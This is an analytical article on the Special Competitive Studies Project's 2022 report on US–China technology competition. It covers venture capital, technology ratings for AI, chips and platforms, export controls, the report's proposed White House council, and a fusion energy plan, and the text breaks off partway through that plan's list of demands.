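# The SCSP report "Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation" (2022)

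## What is the report, and what does it argue?

*Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* is a policy report on how the United States should organise itself to compete with China in technology. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded American think tank chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published it in November 2022. The report tries to explain why the United States had come close to losing its position in several technologies important to its security, including fifth-generation mobile networks (5G) and microelectronics, despite having leading universities, deep capital markets and technology companies with customers worldwide. SCSP argues that the set of actors who produce new technology had changed since the Cold War, but the government's way of dealing with them had not. It calls these actors and the relations between them the "geometry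 of innovation".

### Origin and people

SCSP is the successor to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and which issued its final report in 2021. Schmidt also chaired NSCAI, and SCSP's leaders and part of its staff had worked there. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's president, explained the move from NSCAI to SCSP in the preface to *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), SCSP's first general report ("the September report"). They wrote that the commission had come to see AI as one of a group of strategically important technologies, and that it closed before dealing with most of them.

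Schmidt and Bajraktari modeled SCSP on the Special Studies Project, a bipartisan effort that Nelson Rockefeller set up in the 1950s to define the main problems facing the country in its contest with the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger directed that project, and its papers became the book *Prospect for America*. Kissinger also wrote a letter for the front of the September report comparing the two periods. In both, he saw a rival power, new technology with military and economic consequences, and democracies losing confidence in themselves. Schmidt and Bajraktari wanted to build a "working consensus" for national action, as Rockefeller's group had, and they published a work of advocacy, though one more heavily footnoted than most.

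SCSP worked through six panels, on technology platforms, the economy, society, foreign policy, defence and intelligence. Between October 2021 and August 2022 it held 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts. The Platforms Panel, which produced the November report, had a staff of six, with PJ Maykish as senior adviser and Jefferson Gee and Will Moreland as directors. Its seven outside advisers included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hoffman and Horowitz both invest in start-ups, which is relevant to the report's argument about venture capital. A notice on the first page describes the report as the work of SCSP's staff and "not a consensus document" of the experts who helped. The advisers therefore did not necessarily endorse every finding, though Rice and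 Hoffman both praised the report in SCSP's press release.

### Three texts and a confusing word

SCSP used the title "Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation" twice in 2022. It first appeared on the opening chapter of a report dated 12 September, which covers the work of all six panels. That chapter is an early, short version of the argument. The November report is the fourth of the six panel reports and is more than a hundred pages long. The September report called several options for who should run a national technology strategy worthy of study, while the November report recommends a particular combination of bodies.

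The second chapter of the September report likewise shares its title with the third panel report, *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage* (2022). A separate team under Liza Tobin, with its own advisers, wrote this Economy report, which covers the inputs that technology needs, such as supply chains, digital infrastructure and skilled workers. It calls selective government action on these inputs a "techno-industrial strategy". SCSP meant the two panel reports to fit together, with the economic strategy as the foundation for choosing particular technologies.

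The report uses "platform" in two senses. When it compares American and Chinese internet companies, it uses the familiar sense, which covers services like Google and TikTok. A footnote late in the text instead defines a platform as an endeavour that gathers resources behind a technology goal and so improves the country's position, which would include the Apollo programme but not Facebook. The panel's name uses this second sense.

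### What is at stake

The argument begins with influence abroad. SCSP lists seven "Tech Spheres of Influence" that China is pursuing:

- critical minerals and rare earths;
- communications networks, where Huawei and ZTE held almost 40% of the world market for telecommunications equipment;
- newer sectors such as biotechnology, financial technology and blockchain;
- international technical standards;
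- surveillance tools, data collection and social media;
- arms exports, in which China ranked fourth in the world;
- ports and high-speed railways.

The mechanism is largely commercial. A government buys Chinese equipment because it is competitive and affordable, often with finance and other services included, and then has reasons not to antagonize Beijing. If that is right, warnings about China will not do much by themselves, and somebody has to offer a better product. The seven spheres are not equally strong examples, though. China's hold on rare earths, from the mine to the finished magnet, gives it leverage over something other countries need now, while its position in blockchain, which SCSP describes as a set of low-cost bets, was closer to an aspiration. SCSP concedes that no one sphere is transforming the world and bases its argument on all seven together.

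### From a triangle to five actors

According to SCSP, American innovation during the Cold War rested on a triangle of government, industry and universities. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American research in the Second World War, had argued for this arrangement in 1945 on the grounds that private money alone would not pay for enough of the science that matters greatly to the public. The National Science Foundation followed, and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the federal government also funded the training of scientists.

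Since then the government's share has shrunk. Federally funded research and development (R&D) fell from a peak of 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.62% in 2018, and private companies accounted for almost all the growth in the national total. This comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because it starts at the height of spending on Apollo and measures R&D as a share of GDP. The American economy more than quadrupled over the period, so federal R&D spending still rose in real terms. SCSP claims that as the government's share fell, it also lost the power to set the direction of research.

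Large companies used to run laboratories that did basic science alongside product development. The alumni of AT&T's Bell Labs, for example, include 14 Nobel laureates. Most such laboratories have since declined, and companies now spend mainly on applied work in narrow fields. That leaves expensive, novel research to universities, national laboratories and start-ups.

Start-ups depend on venture capital, the first of SCSP's two new actors. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. A typical fund lasts about ten years, but a "deep tech" company (one developing new reactors, materials or kinds of chip, for example) can easily need longer than that to reach a market, so investors tend to put their money elsewhere. About 75% of venture investment in American start-ups in 2019 went to software and to consumer and business products,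 and less than 10% went to fields such as telecommunications, computer hardware and energy, according to figures that SCSP took from the economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda. In 2021, according to the Economy report, software drew roughly ten times as much venture money as hardware.

The pattern is real, but it is a poor measure of strategic neglect because "software" includes AI, which SCSP puts first among the technologies the country must not lose. Some unknown part of that 75% was therefore going where SCSP wanted it.

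The second new actor is "the crowd", meaning people who use the internet to fund or organise research outside the usual institutions. The examples are crowdfunding, the Fast Grants that paid for Covid-19 research at short notice, and research collectives that run on blockchains. SCSP doesn't say how much money any of this involves. It looks very small compared with the federal budget or the venture industry, and the report's argument would lose little without it.

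### The 46% figure

The report's case that start-ups have displaced the old triangle relies heavily on one figure. It states that public companies with venture backing, "not major industry leaders", accounted for 46% of all American R&D in 2019, counting government and university R&D in the total. It cites *The Economic Impact of Venture Capital*, a study by two finance professors, Gornall and Strebulaev.

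The abstracts of that study use a different measure. In the 2015 version, venture-backed firms account for 44% of the R&D done by American *public companies*, a total that excludes government, universities and all private firms. In a later version, which the blog Isegoria quoted in 2025, the share is 62%, again of public companies only. The 46% figure appears in neither abstract, but it could still be roughly right. If venture-backed firms did 62% of public companies' R&D and 46% of the nation's, then public companies together spent about three-quarters as much on R&D as the whole country, which is possible given how much of the national total business pays for. That comparison is loose, though, because company accounts include research done abroad and the national total does not. The 46% figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

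A worse problem is that the words "not major industry leaders" are wrong. The study counts a company as venture-backed if it ever took venture money, no matter how long ago. Strebulaev and Gornall (2015), summarising their own work, give Google, Intel and FedEx as examples. The venture capital trade association, NVCA (2025), also includes Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which were the six largest public companies in the United States at the time of its count. A large part of the 46%, whatever its exact base, is therefore research spending by the biggest companies in the world.

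Venture capital is still important. ITIF's *Venture Capital and Advanced Technologies Drive US Employment* (2025) reports Census Bureau findings that venture-funded firms were 0.2% of American firms between 2018 and 2022 and employed 12.5% of the workforce. But the numbers on who does the research fit a new generation of giants replacing the old one at least as well as they fit SCSP's account of a splintered landscape in which start-ups have taken over from established industry. It is much easier for a government to talk to half a dozen giants than to gather thousands of small firms.

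### The comparison with China

SCSP observes that China now has much the same kinds of actors as the United States: strong universities, start-ups, corporate laboratories and a venture industry that invested a record $130.6 billion in 2021. The two countries differ in how the state relates to these actors, and SCSP draws four contrasts.

Beijing steers venture capital partly through "guidance funds", in which local and provincial governments combine public and private money. About 2,000 of these funds raised almost $1 trillion between 2015 and 2021. In 2022 a "traffic light" system of rules began to direct investors towards favoured sectors and away from quick returns in internet software. The Chinese state is also more hands-on at every stage of innovation, using subsidies, limits on foreign competitors and forced technology transfers, because it wants Chinese firms to dominate all fields.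 It picks national champions in areas it considers strategic, and a "little giants" programme extends this practice to small firms, which get tax breaks and some protection from regulatory crackdowns. Under the policy of military-civil fusion, China puts civilian technology at the service of its armed forces. Chinese law lets the state compel companies to cooperate, whereas American companies can choose whether to work with the Pentagon, but much of the Chinese policy in practice consists of incentives such as industrial zones and special funds.

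This is good evidence of what Beijing intends and how much it spends, but it shows little about results. SCSP admits that whether steering venture money works "remains to be seen", and on the military-civil funds it cites an analysis by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies whose title calls them "Big but Not Necessarily Effective". Schmidt and Bajraktari had themselves warned, in the preface to the September report, that Americans have a long habit of misplaced anxiety about centrally planned rivals. The four contrasts show that China is better organised to direct its innovators, but they don't show that direction produces better technology, which the whole comparison depends on.

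### Why government should convene

SCSP concludes that the federal government should be "a convener and agenda setter", in a process that companies and investors join voluntarily. Most of the money and much of the knowledge now sit outside government, so Washington cannot just pay for the research itself, as it did in the 1950s. Private actors have no particular reason to look after the national interest. Venture capital developed in decades when great-power rivalry was fading, and its investors seldom had to think about it. Someone has to bring these actors together and set goals, and only the federal government has the standing to do that. SCSP rejects state control of the new sources of funding, and it does not want the state alone to direct science. Copying China would sacrifice the advantages of an open system and probably would not work on American investors.

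The report's argument is weakest where it moves from diagnosis to remedy. Venture funds avoid deep tech for two reasons, and convening helps with only one of them. If investors stay away because they don't understand a field, a forum that puts them in touch with experts may well bring in new money. But a forum can't help a fund that must return its capital in ten years to back a reactor that needs fifteen. Financing the reactor takes public money, a guaranteed buyer or a different kind of fund. SCSP's own historical examples support this. Apollo ran on federal contracts, and the government was the only customer for integrated circuits until 1964. SCSP does include incentives and purchases among the tools of its plans, but success would depend mostly on those tools and little on the new geometry.

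Agenda-setting also assumes that officials can tell which technologies deserve priority. SCSP acknowledges that there is "no tried-and-true method" for choosing them, and recalls the Cold War bomber and missile "gaps", which turned out not to exist. The uncoordinated American system was ahead in five of the twelve technologies that SCSP rated and behind in three. By SCSP's own account, one of those leads, in internet platforms, came from private effort, and government mostly did not interfere.

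SCSP also offers a rival explanation for the losses. The September report says that American companies moved production to cheap suppliers abroad because it made good business sense, and that this devastated manufacturing at home. The Economy report adds Chinese subsidies and a shortage of capital for hardware. Offshoring and subsidies explain much of why China led in batteries and drones, and neither has much to do with the rise of venture capital or the crowd. To the extent that they caused the losses, the report on supply chains is the more useful of the two November reports.

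## What did it say about AI, microelectronics and internet platforms, and how has that held up?

SCSP compared the United States with China in twelve technologies to find out where the United States was falling behind. The staff chose measures to suit each technology, such as market share for drones and patents for synthetic biology. They used public data to judge whether the United States led, China led or the field was "contested". They also forecast how each comparison would shift up to 2025, based on plans and early investment as well as current results. Those forecasts can now be checked because 2025 has passed.

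Each judgement has a confidence level of low, moderate or high, based on the staff's opinion of their own evidence. SCSP calls this a "confidence interval", but it is unrelated to the statistical term. Confidence is lower where the staff had to use a substitute for the measure they wanted, or where a forecast relied on statements of intent instead of money already spent.

| Technology | Rating in November 2022 (confidence) | Direction to 2025 (confidence) |
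|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Contested (moderate) | Contested (moderate) |
| Internet platforms | US lead (high) | US (moderate) |
| Synthetic biology | US lead (low) | US (low) |
| Biopharmaceuticals | US lead (moderate) | Contested (moderate) |
| 5G | China lead (moderate) | Contested (low) |
| Next-generation networks | Contested (moderate) | Contested (low) |
| Fusion energy | US lead (high) | US (low) |
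| Advanced batteries | China lead (high) | China (high) |
| Quantum computing | US lead (moderate) | Contested (low) |
| Semiconductors | Contested (moderate) | US (low) |
| Advanced manufacturing | Contested (moderate) | China (low) |
| Commercial drones | China lead (high) | China (high) |

SCSP rates a technology "contested" when the United States and China are close, but also when both do badly on the chosen measure, which is part of the reason semiconductors received the label. The main text says that contested technologies "hang on a knife's edge", although according to the appendix the rating does not require a close race. The comparison also leaves out allies, so it counts neither TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, nor ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines for making them. Yet American chip designers depend on TSMC, and much of Washington's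 leverage over China depends on ASML.

SCSP warned that in many cases the trend lines pointed to American leads slipping away, but the table is milder. Of its twelve trends, three favour China (biopharmaceuticals, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing), two favour the United States (5G and semiconductors), and seven show no change.

The strength of the evidence behind the ratings also varies widely. It is strong for batteries, where China had 77% of the world's lithium-ion production capacity in 2020, against 9% for the United States, and refined most of the minerals used. For synthetic biology, SCSP relied partly on an American industry association that counted 354 firms in the United States and four in China. A gap that wide probably reflects which firms the association knew of more than how many existed, and SCSP sensibly gave the rating low confidence.

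In advanced manufacturing, SCSP put the United States slightly ahead, with 255 robots per 10,000 workers to China's 246, but noted that China had only 49 in 2015. Its forecast of a Chinese advantage soon began to come true. In December 2022, the International Federation of Robotics reported that China had overtaken the United States on this measure.

### The techno-industrial strategy

In one chapter of the September report, SCSP named microelectronics, 5G and AI as the three biggest "battlegrounds" and blamed the near-misses there on nobody in government having the job of spotting such technologies. SCSP did not write an action plan for AI or chips, and the chapter's remedies are general. They are to watch for emerging technologies, write national plans and gather resources to carry them out. The specific measures are in the Economy report and in the chapter of the September report that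 summarises it.

The techno-industrial strategy that SCSP sets out in the Economy report starts from a particular diagnosis. American scientists did much of the basic research behind lithium-ion batteries, solar panels, drones and microelectronics, and East Asian factories now make them at scale. The country therefore needs help with production and adoption more than with invention. The strategy has five headings:

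- "Production" covers physical inputs, including stockpiles of rare earths, a North American battery industry and chip factories.
- "Pipes" means digital infrastructure, such as fibre-optic cable and more radio spectrum for 5G.
- "People" covers technical education, visas for skilled foreigners and retraining for workers whose jobs automation changes.
- "Project" is about projecting financial power abroad, through faster dollar payment systems and more export finance for technology companies.
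- "Pushback" is the defensive part, with investment screening, export controls, limits on Chinese access to the American market, and sanctions prepared in advance for a military crisis.

SCSP wanted the government to create demand where the market fell short and then let firms compete to meet it. It accepted that some of this spending would be wasted. It also wanted "patient capital", meaning public and private funds that can wait much longer for a return than a venture fund.

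### Artificial intelligence

SCSP assessed AI as a "stack" of layers: computing power, data, algorithms, applications and talent, with government policy alongside. The United States led in the design of advanced chips and in new algorithms, where OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was widely imitated after 2020. American researchers had 1,431 papers accepted at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, against 411 for Chinese researchers. China had more data, wider use of computer vision (mostly for surveillance) and more patent citations. At least eight Chinese organisations had also released their own large language or image models.

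SCSP never says how much each layer counts. If chips, algorithms and researchers counted most, its evidence would support an American lead. The evidence supports "contested" only if data and surveillance software also count heavily.

The report based its case for China's advantage in data on figures from the market research firm IDC. IDC estimated that China generated 7.6 zettabytes in 2018 and the United States 6.9 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), and forecast 48.6 for China and 30.6 for the United States in 2025. Video surveillance accounted for much of the growth, and SCSP conceded that such footage might be of little use for other kinds of AI. In the Economy report, published the same month, SCSP cites the same IDC study but says the two countries are even in data volume. It adds that American companies have data of unmatched quality and variety because their users are all over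 the world.

Even if IDC's forecast was exactly right, this measure was almost useless for predicting which country would build the better AI model. The language models that have driven AI since 2022 learned mostly from text and computer code, much of it from the open internet, where developers in either country can collect it.

SCSP correctly saw that training AI models was getting cheaper, but it was too reassured by this trend. In October 2022, the start-up Mosaic claimed it could train a model equivalent to GPT-3 for $450,000, when the original had cost millions. SCSP expected falling costs to bring in new developers in both countries. Matching an old model did keep getting cheaper, but building the best one became far more expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. SCSP's assessment of AI had only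 one sentence on hardware, but access to large numbers of advanced chips became one of the main limits on progress.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the month the report came out. American companies had a clear lead in language models until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download. As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but they are the best open-weight models, which users can run and modify on their own computers.

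The label "contested" understated the American position on the best models, where the US leads by some months. But the label was a more useful forecast than a prediction of lasting American dominance would have been. China's strength in open models also fits SCSP's argument about influence abroad fairly well, because a government or company that wants to run a capable model itself has good reason to choose a Chinese one.

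For AI, the September report mostly recommended widening access to computing power and data and attracting skilled immigrants. It called for a national data strategy and a National Research Cloud, which would give academics, non-profits and small firms resources that only large companies could afford. It also called for faster green cards for workers in strategic fields and a new "Innovator" visa. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of a shared AI research resource, which was close to what SCSP had proposed. The pilot's computing power was tiny compared with that of the leading companies, and it could help universities much more than it could affect the race with China.

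### Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act

For chips, SCSP combined four measures: control of the inputs to production, domestic production or access to chips made elsewhere, the workforce, and state support. The results were mixed. Three American companies dominated chip-design software, and China could not make the equipment needed for the most advanced chips. But the United States had only 12% of world production in 2020, compared with China's 15%, and a forecast for 2030 put the shares at 10% and 24%. Taiwan's TSMC made 92% of the advanced chips that American companies designed. China also relied on Taiwan, for roughly 70% of all its chips.

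The United States was short of as many as 90,000 chip workers, and China was short of about 300,000 engineers. China had allocated close to $200 billion to the chip industry since 2014. The United States responded with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $39 billion in incentives for factories, $11 billion for research, and a tax credit for building plants.

The production shares are weaker evidence than they look, because they count output by location and lump simple chips together with the most advanced. The 2030 forecast also came from a 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. It predates the law Congress passed to change the trend, so it is best read as an estimate of what would have happened without new subsidies. In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the same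 two organisations forecast that the American share of capacity would rise to 14% by 2032.

SCSP's forecast that chips were trending towards the United States rested on new factories, new export controls and Intel. Intel's published plans were to start production at 2 and 1.8 nanometres in 2024, ahead of TSMC and Samsung. (These names once described the size of a chip's features but now mark successive generations, with smaller numbers more advanced.) SCSP had been more careful in its September report, writing that Intel's "aggressive roadmap" might allow it to compete at the leading edge by 2025.

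The caution was right. Intel dropped its 2-nanometre process in September 2024 before selling any products made with it. Its 1.8-nanometre process reached volume production in Arizona only in late 2025, at about the time TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan. Intel also put off the opening of its Ohio plant to 2030 or later. SCSP measured something that mattered, but its forecast was wrong because it accepted a struggling company's timetable.

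The broader forecast has proved more accurate, largely because of TSMC. The company's first Arizona plant began making 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024, and in March 2025 it raised its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion. In 2022 SCSP could say that the country made no leading-edge chips, which is no longer true. But most of the world's advanced production remains in Taiwan, so the danger that most worried SCSP has shrunk only a little.

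Chinese chipmaking also did better than SCSP's evidence suggested. SCSP noted in a footnote that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had reportedly reached 7 nanometres but had not yet shown it could produce at scale. In August 2023, ten months after Washington imposed its toughest export controls, Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a mass-market phone. SMIC still had no access to ASML's most advanced machines, which made further progress slow and costly.

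SCSP wanted the CHIPS Act to do more than build new factories. Its Economy report urged the government to back high-risk research through the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a new public-private body. It also recommended setting aside up to $1 billion for chip start-ups, because China had formed six times as many as the United States in the previous year. Finally, it proposed a Semiconductor Industry Investment Fund to put public money into private and regional investment funds. The fund managers would make the final decisions, so that officials would avoid "picking winners".

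The Commerce Department distributed the factory money much as Congress intended, and had signed awards worth more than $30 billion by January 2025. In August 2025, however, it took back $7.4 billion in research funding from the non-profit that ran the technology centre. That same month the government converted grants to Intel into a stake of almost 10% in the company, worth $8.9 billion. The government thereby took more financial risk, as SCSP had asked, but in a single company that officials had chosen.

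About 40% of high-skilled chip workers in the United States were born abroad, so SCSP wanted to exempt chip engineers with advanced degrees from the limits on green cards and increase the number of H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners. Policy moved away from this advice in September 2025, when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications.

### Export controls

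On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Washington had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, but at an SCSP event that September, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that it would now "maintain as large of a lead as possible". SCSP supported the change and expected the new rules to seriously damage China's chip industry. It also warned that American leverage might not last, because each restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply.

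SCSP wanted the controls to go further. It urged Washington to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to join, since their companies could otherwise keep selling the equipment. Both governments adopted restrictions in 2023. SCSP also argued that rules aimed at particular buyers were too easy to evade through subsidiaries, shell companies and headquarters abroad. It wanted controls on sensitive goods to cover every company with Chinese owners, wherever it was based. In October 2023 the Commerce Department took a step in that direction by extending its chip rules to companies outside China whose headquarters or parent company was in China.

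SCSP also wanted the government to screen American investment in Chinese technology, by executive order if Congress did not act, because the expertise that came with the money often helped China more than the money itself. President Biden issued such an order in August 2023, and the rules took effect in January 2025.

Since then the US has both loosened and tightened the controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. That is hard to reconcile with keeping as large a lead as possible. On 19 November 2026 a new rule tightened the controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting time on Nvidia chips in other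 countries, which let them use the chips without importing them.

SCSP had seen that the location of a Chinese company's headquarters could defeat a rule, but it thought of the problem mainly as one of ownership and shipment. A Chinese company that rents computing power doesn't need anything shipped to it. Its need to rent also shows how much Chinese AI still depends on American hardware. The Business Times (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If that is right, effective controls do slow Chinese developers down, but the rental gap kept the controls from being fully effective for four years.

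### Internet platforms

SCSP had high confidence in an American lead in internet platforms, but only moderate confidence in its ratings for AI and semiconductors. It wanted to measure the share of each company's users who live outside its home country but could not find that figure, so it used monthly users, search market share and stock market value instead. American companies owned the four largest social networks in October 2022, and Google handled 92% of searches worldwide. SCSP's method implies that using these substitutes should have lowered its confidence, but the American lead was wide enough for rough measures to suffice.

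The report used TikTok as a warning about internet platforms. TikTok had the fifth-largest number of users in the world, even without counting its separate Chinese version, and was the most downloaded app of 2021. SCSP slightly overstated TikTok's popularity when it called it the top social media app among North American teenagers. The Pew Research Center survey it cites covered only the United States and found that more teenagers used YouTube (95%) than TikTok (67%).

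The stock market comparison has a more serious flaw. It shows Chinese internet companies far behind American ones, but it leaves out the Chinese company that mattered most to the argument, TikTok's owner ByteDance, because ByteDance's shares are not publicly traded. Investors valued ByteDance at about $280 billion in mid-2022.

By the time SCSP wrote, courts had blocked Trump's 2020 order banning TikTok, and Biden had replaced it with a review of foreign apps. In the Economy report, SCSP proposed judging such platforms by who owned and controlled them, whether outsiders could audit them and how sensitive their data was. It also wanted reciprocity, since China made some American companies spend heavily, sometimes $1 billion or more, to store Chinese users' data inside the country. For example, the government could require TikTok to keep American data in the United States or open its source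 code to inspection. If existing powers were not enough, SCSP wanted new ones.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The law made ownership the deciding criterion, though SCSP had treated it as one of several. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Trump then repeatedly put off enforcement. In January 2026, a new joint venture took charge of American users' data and of the app's recommendation algorithm in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance kept 19.9%.

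The forecast of a continuing American lead was correct, and TikTok is still the main exception. But the largest change in how people find information came from a type of service that SCSP did not count as a platform. Many people now ask AI chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and the most widely used chatbots worldwide, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are American. Google's share of the search market doesn't measure this competition, and would have looked just as reassuring if a Chinese company had taken the lead in chatbots first.

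## How did it want the government to choose and back technologies?

SCSP proposed a permanent process in which officials would work with volunteers from companies, universities and investment firms to choose technologies, write a plan for each and find the money to carry it out. Each plan, called a Technology Action Plan, would set one bold technical goal and lay out the policy, money, infrastructure and people needed to reach it. SCSP cited precedents such as Apollo and Operation Warp Speed, the programme that rushed Covid-19 vaccines into production. In both, the government set a target and relied on private know-how to reach it.

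### The six steps

The steps are called strategy, study, curate, resource, implement and organise. In the strategy step, a new White House body, the Technology Competitiveness Council, would decide which technologies need national attention. Its staff would work through three groups of questions:

- the technology: how far its effects could reach, what it would do in particular fields, and how it would add to national power;
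- the rival: where China, or another competitor, stands and where it is heading;
- the home ecosystem: where American companies are doing well unaided, where they need help, and which obstacles and partners matter.

SCSP sets no passing score for its questions, and it acknowledges that someone worried about threats will weigh the answers differently from someone looking for opportunities. The questions can make a debate about priorities more orderly, but they can't settle it. SCSP's staff used them to pick six sectors for 2025 to 2030, including AI, biotechnology and energy, but sectors this broad leave most of the hard choices open.

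People outside government have many of the answers, so the study step relies on "horizon scanners", people who already follow new technology for their own purposes. They include venture capitalists, banks, consultants, academics, journalists and science fiction writers. Federal offices also scan the horizon, but each does so for its own mission. These outside volunteers could report only to a central office, share findings with one another, or do some of both. SCSP ran an informal network of this kind in its first year and expected members to share their conclusions more readily than their methods.

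SCSP expects volunteers to join partly to learn about their blind spots, and partly to get help against technology theft or to argue for regulatory changes. That last motive deserves more caution than SCSP gives it. An investor in quantum start-ups, for example, has a reason to forecast a bright future for quantum computing. SCSP also suggests making the network's reports anonymous to protect contributors' secrets, which would make such interests harder to spot.

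The findings pass to the curate step, where the Council would bring in technologists to help write the plans. A request from national leaders could trigger a plan, as could a regular review or an urgent problem like 5G. The authors would first have to work out how much the government needs to do, and SCSP describes four ways in which an American advantage can arise:

- The market produces it alone, as with internet platforms, and the government only has to help preserve it.
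- The government gives a market a push. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a contest for driverless vehicles that set off a wave of private work. Biomanufacturing might need a costlier push, such as help with start-up costs.
- The government creates the market by being the customer, as it did for nuclear weapons and early integrated circuits.
- Industry teaches the government what a technology can do. In Ukraine, companies such as SpaceX and Microsoft offered services that kept people online and solved logistics problems.

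This is the most useful part of the process because it makes planners ask whether a technology needs public money before they offer any. It is harder to apply in advance than these examples suggest, because SCSP sorted them with hindsight.

A finished plan has a technical part and a policy part. The technical part sets a goal that may look impossible but has a realistic deadline, and explains how to reach it in enough detail for an investor to judge. It also gives the cost and possible sources of money, names the best team or teams, and makes one "national mission manager" responsible for the result. The policy part covers infrastructure, supply chains, regulation, incentives for industry, and skilled workers.

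In the resource step, the Council would look for money for the plan. SCSP wanted it to bring together private equity firms, philanthropies and wealthy individuals as well as venture funds. It would do this one sector at a time, because uncertain rules may deter investors from one technology and high initial costs from another. Officials would use a standard nine-point scale of technical maturity to decide which investors to approach. For a few very ambitious goals, the government could offer prizes or hire companies to meet its targets.

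The implement step is meant mainly to keep plans going when presidents change. No single agency is responsible for AI as NASA was for Apollo, so the Council would track each plan across administrations, checking that it had one capable leader, the right participants, enough money, an ambitious timetable and a way of reporting to the president or Congress. In the organise step, the participants would use the lessons from this work to draft a new charter for American science, updating Vannevar Bush's of 1945. SCSP says little about what the charter would contain.

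### Where the process would live

SCSP compared possible homes for the process against eight criteria:

- access to senior public leaders;
- the capacity to deal routinely with private-sector leaders;
- a focus on competition with rivals;
- a broad range of technologies;
- independent analysis;
- an accountable arm that can act;
- a long life, with some continuity of staff;
- the power to signal that the issue is a priority.

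The National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, has the access and the authority. But its staff avoid regular contact with companies for fear of seeming to favour some of them, and they are usually busy with immediate crises. They also change jobs often, and any president can reorganise the council.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has scientific expertise but little power over other agencies, and its access to the president is inconsistent. SCSP also worried that turning it into a competition office would deprive the president of broader scientific advice. OSTP could assign horizon scanning to the research institute that supports it, but in 2020 that institute had only 40 full-time staff and a budget of $4.74 million. SCSP also rejected the National Science and Technology Council for similar reasons.

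SCSP then rated four models:

| Model | What it would be | Rating | Main weaknesses SCSP admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed existing bodies | A deputy national security adviser for emerging technology, with staff from the NSC, OSTP and the National Economic Council | Moderately effective | Urgent work crowds out long-term work; a later president can undo it |
| The Council with the Office | A White House council that writes and enforces plans, and a separate Office of Global Competition Analysis that studies technologies | Highly effective | A president can ignore the Council; companies may not share data with the Office |
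| U.S. Advanced Technology Forum | A nonprofit chartered by Congress, with a bipartisan board | Moderately effective | Uncertain access to officials; no power over regulation or public money |
| Private nonprofit | A similar organisation that depends on philanthropy | Less effective | No formal access to officials; its donors raise doubts about its independence |

The criteria themselves favour a new institution, because an existing office can hardly send a new signal and has to change its habits to gain a new focus. SCSP doesn't say how much each criterion counts, so a reader who cared most about quick results could reasonably prefer the reforms, which SCSP expected to meet less resistance inside government.

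SCSP recommended a hybrid of the Council, the Office and the Forum. The vice president or a new presidential assistant would run the Council. Its staff would write the plans, oversee the appointment of mission managers and convene investors. The Office would sit outside the White House, possibly as a federally funded research centre, so that its analysts could stay for years and work away from daily politics. Bills to create the Council and the Office were already before Congress. SCSP added the Forum because companies might fear that regulators would use their data against them, and because a small White House staff could not deal with many investors.

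The Forum addresses those two problems, but it overlaps with the Office and the Council. Both the Forum and the Office would do horizon scanning. As SCSP describes it, a stand-alone Forum would also write action plans and assign mission managers, which the Council would do in the hybrid. SCSP says the Forum would not need to be the "action arm" if the Council existed, but doesn't specify whether the Forum would still write its own plans.

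The hybrid does not solve the problem of an uninterested president, who could leave a White House office unused even if the law kept it in existence. SCSP gives the example of the National Space Council, which Congress established in 1989 but which did not operate from 1993 to 2017. This is a serious weakness because the design's main purpose is to keep plans going from one president to the next.

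### The fusion plan

The report's appendix contains a sample action plan for fusion energy. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, while existing nuclear power stations split heavy ones. Since the Council did not exist, SCSP, a privately funded nonprofit, was doing its work, so the plan is also a small test of the model SCSP rated lowest. SCSP issued the same plan as a separate document, *From the Lab to the Grid*, in February 2023.

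The plan has five main demands:

- at least three pilot plants in the United States delivering power to the grid by 2030;
- the full $325 million that Congress had authorised for the Energy Department's milestone programme, of which it had so far appropriated $50 million;
- an Office of Fusion Energy in the department, with its own budget and a commercial mission;
- a national mission manager with legal and budgetary authority;
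- a decision within a year to regulate fusion under the rules for radioactive by-products (known as Part 30) and not like nuclear fission.

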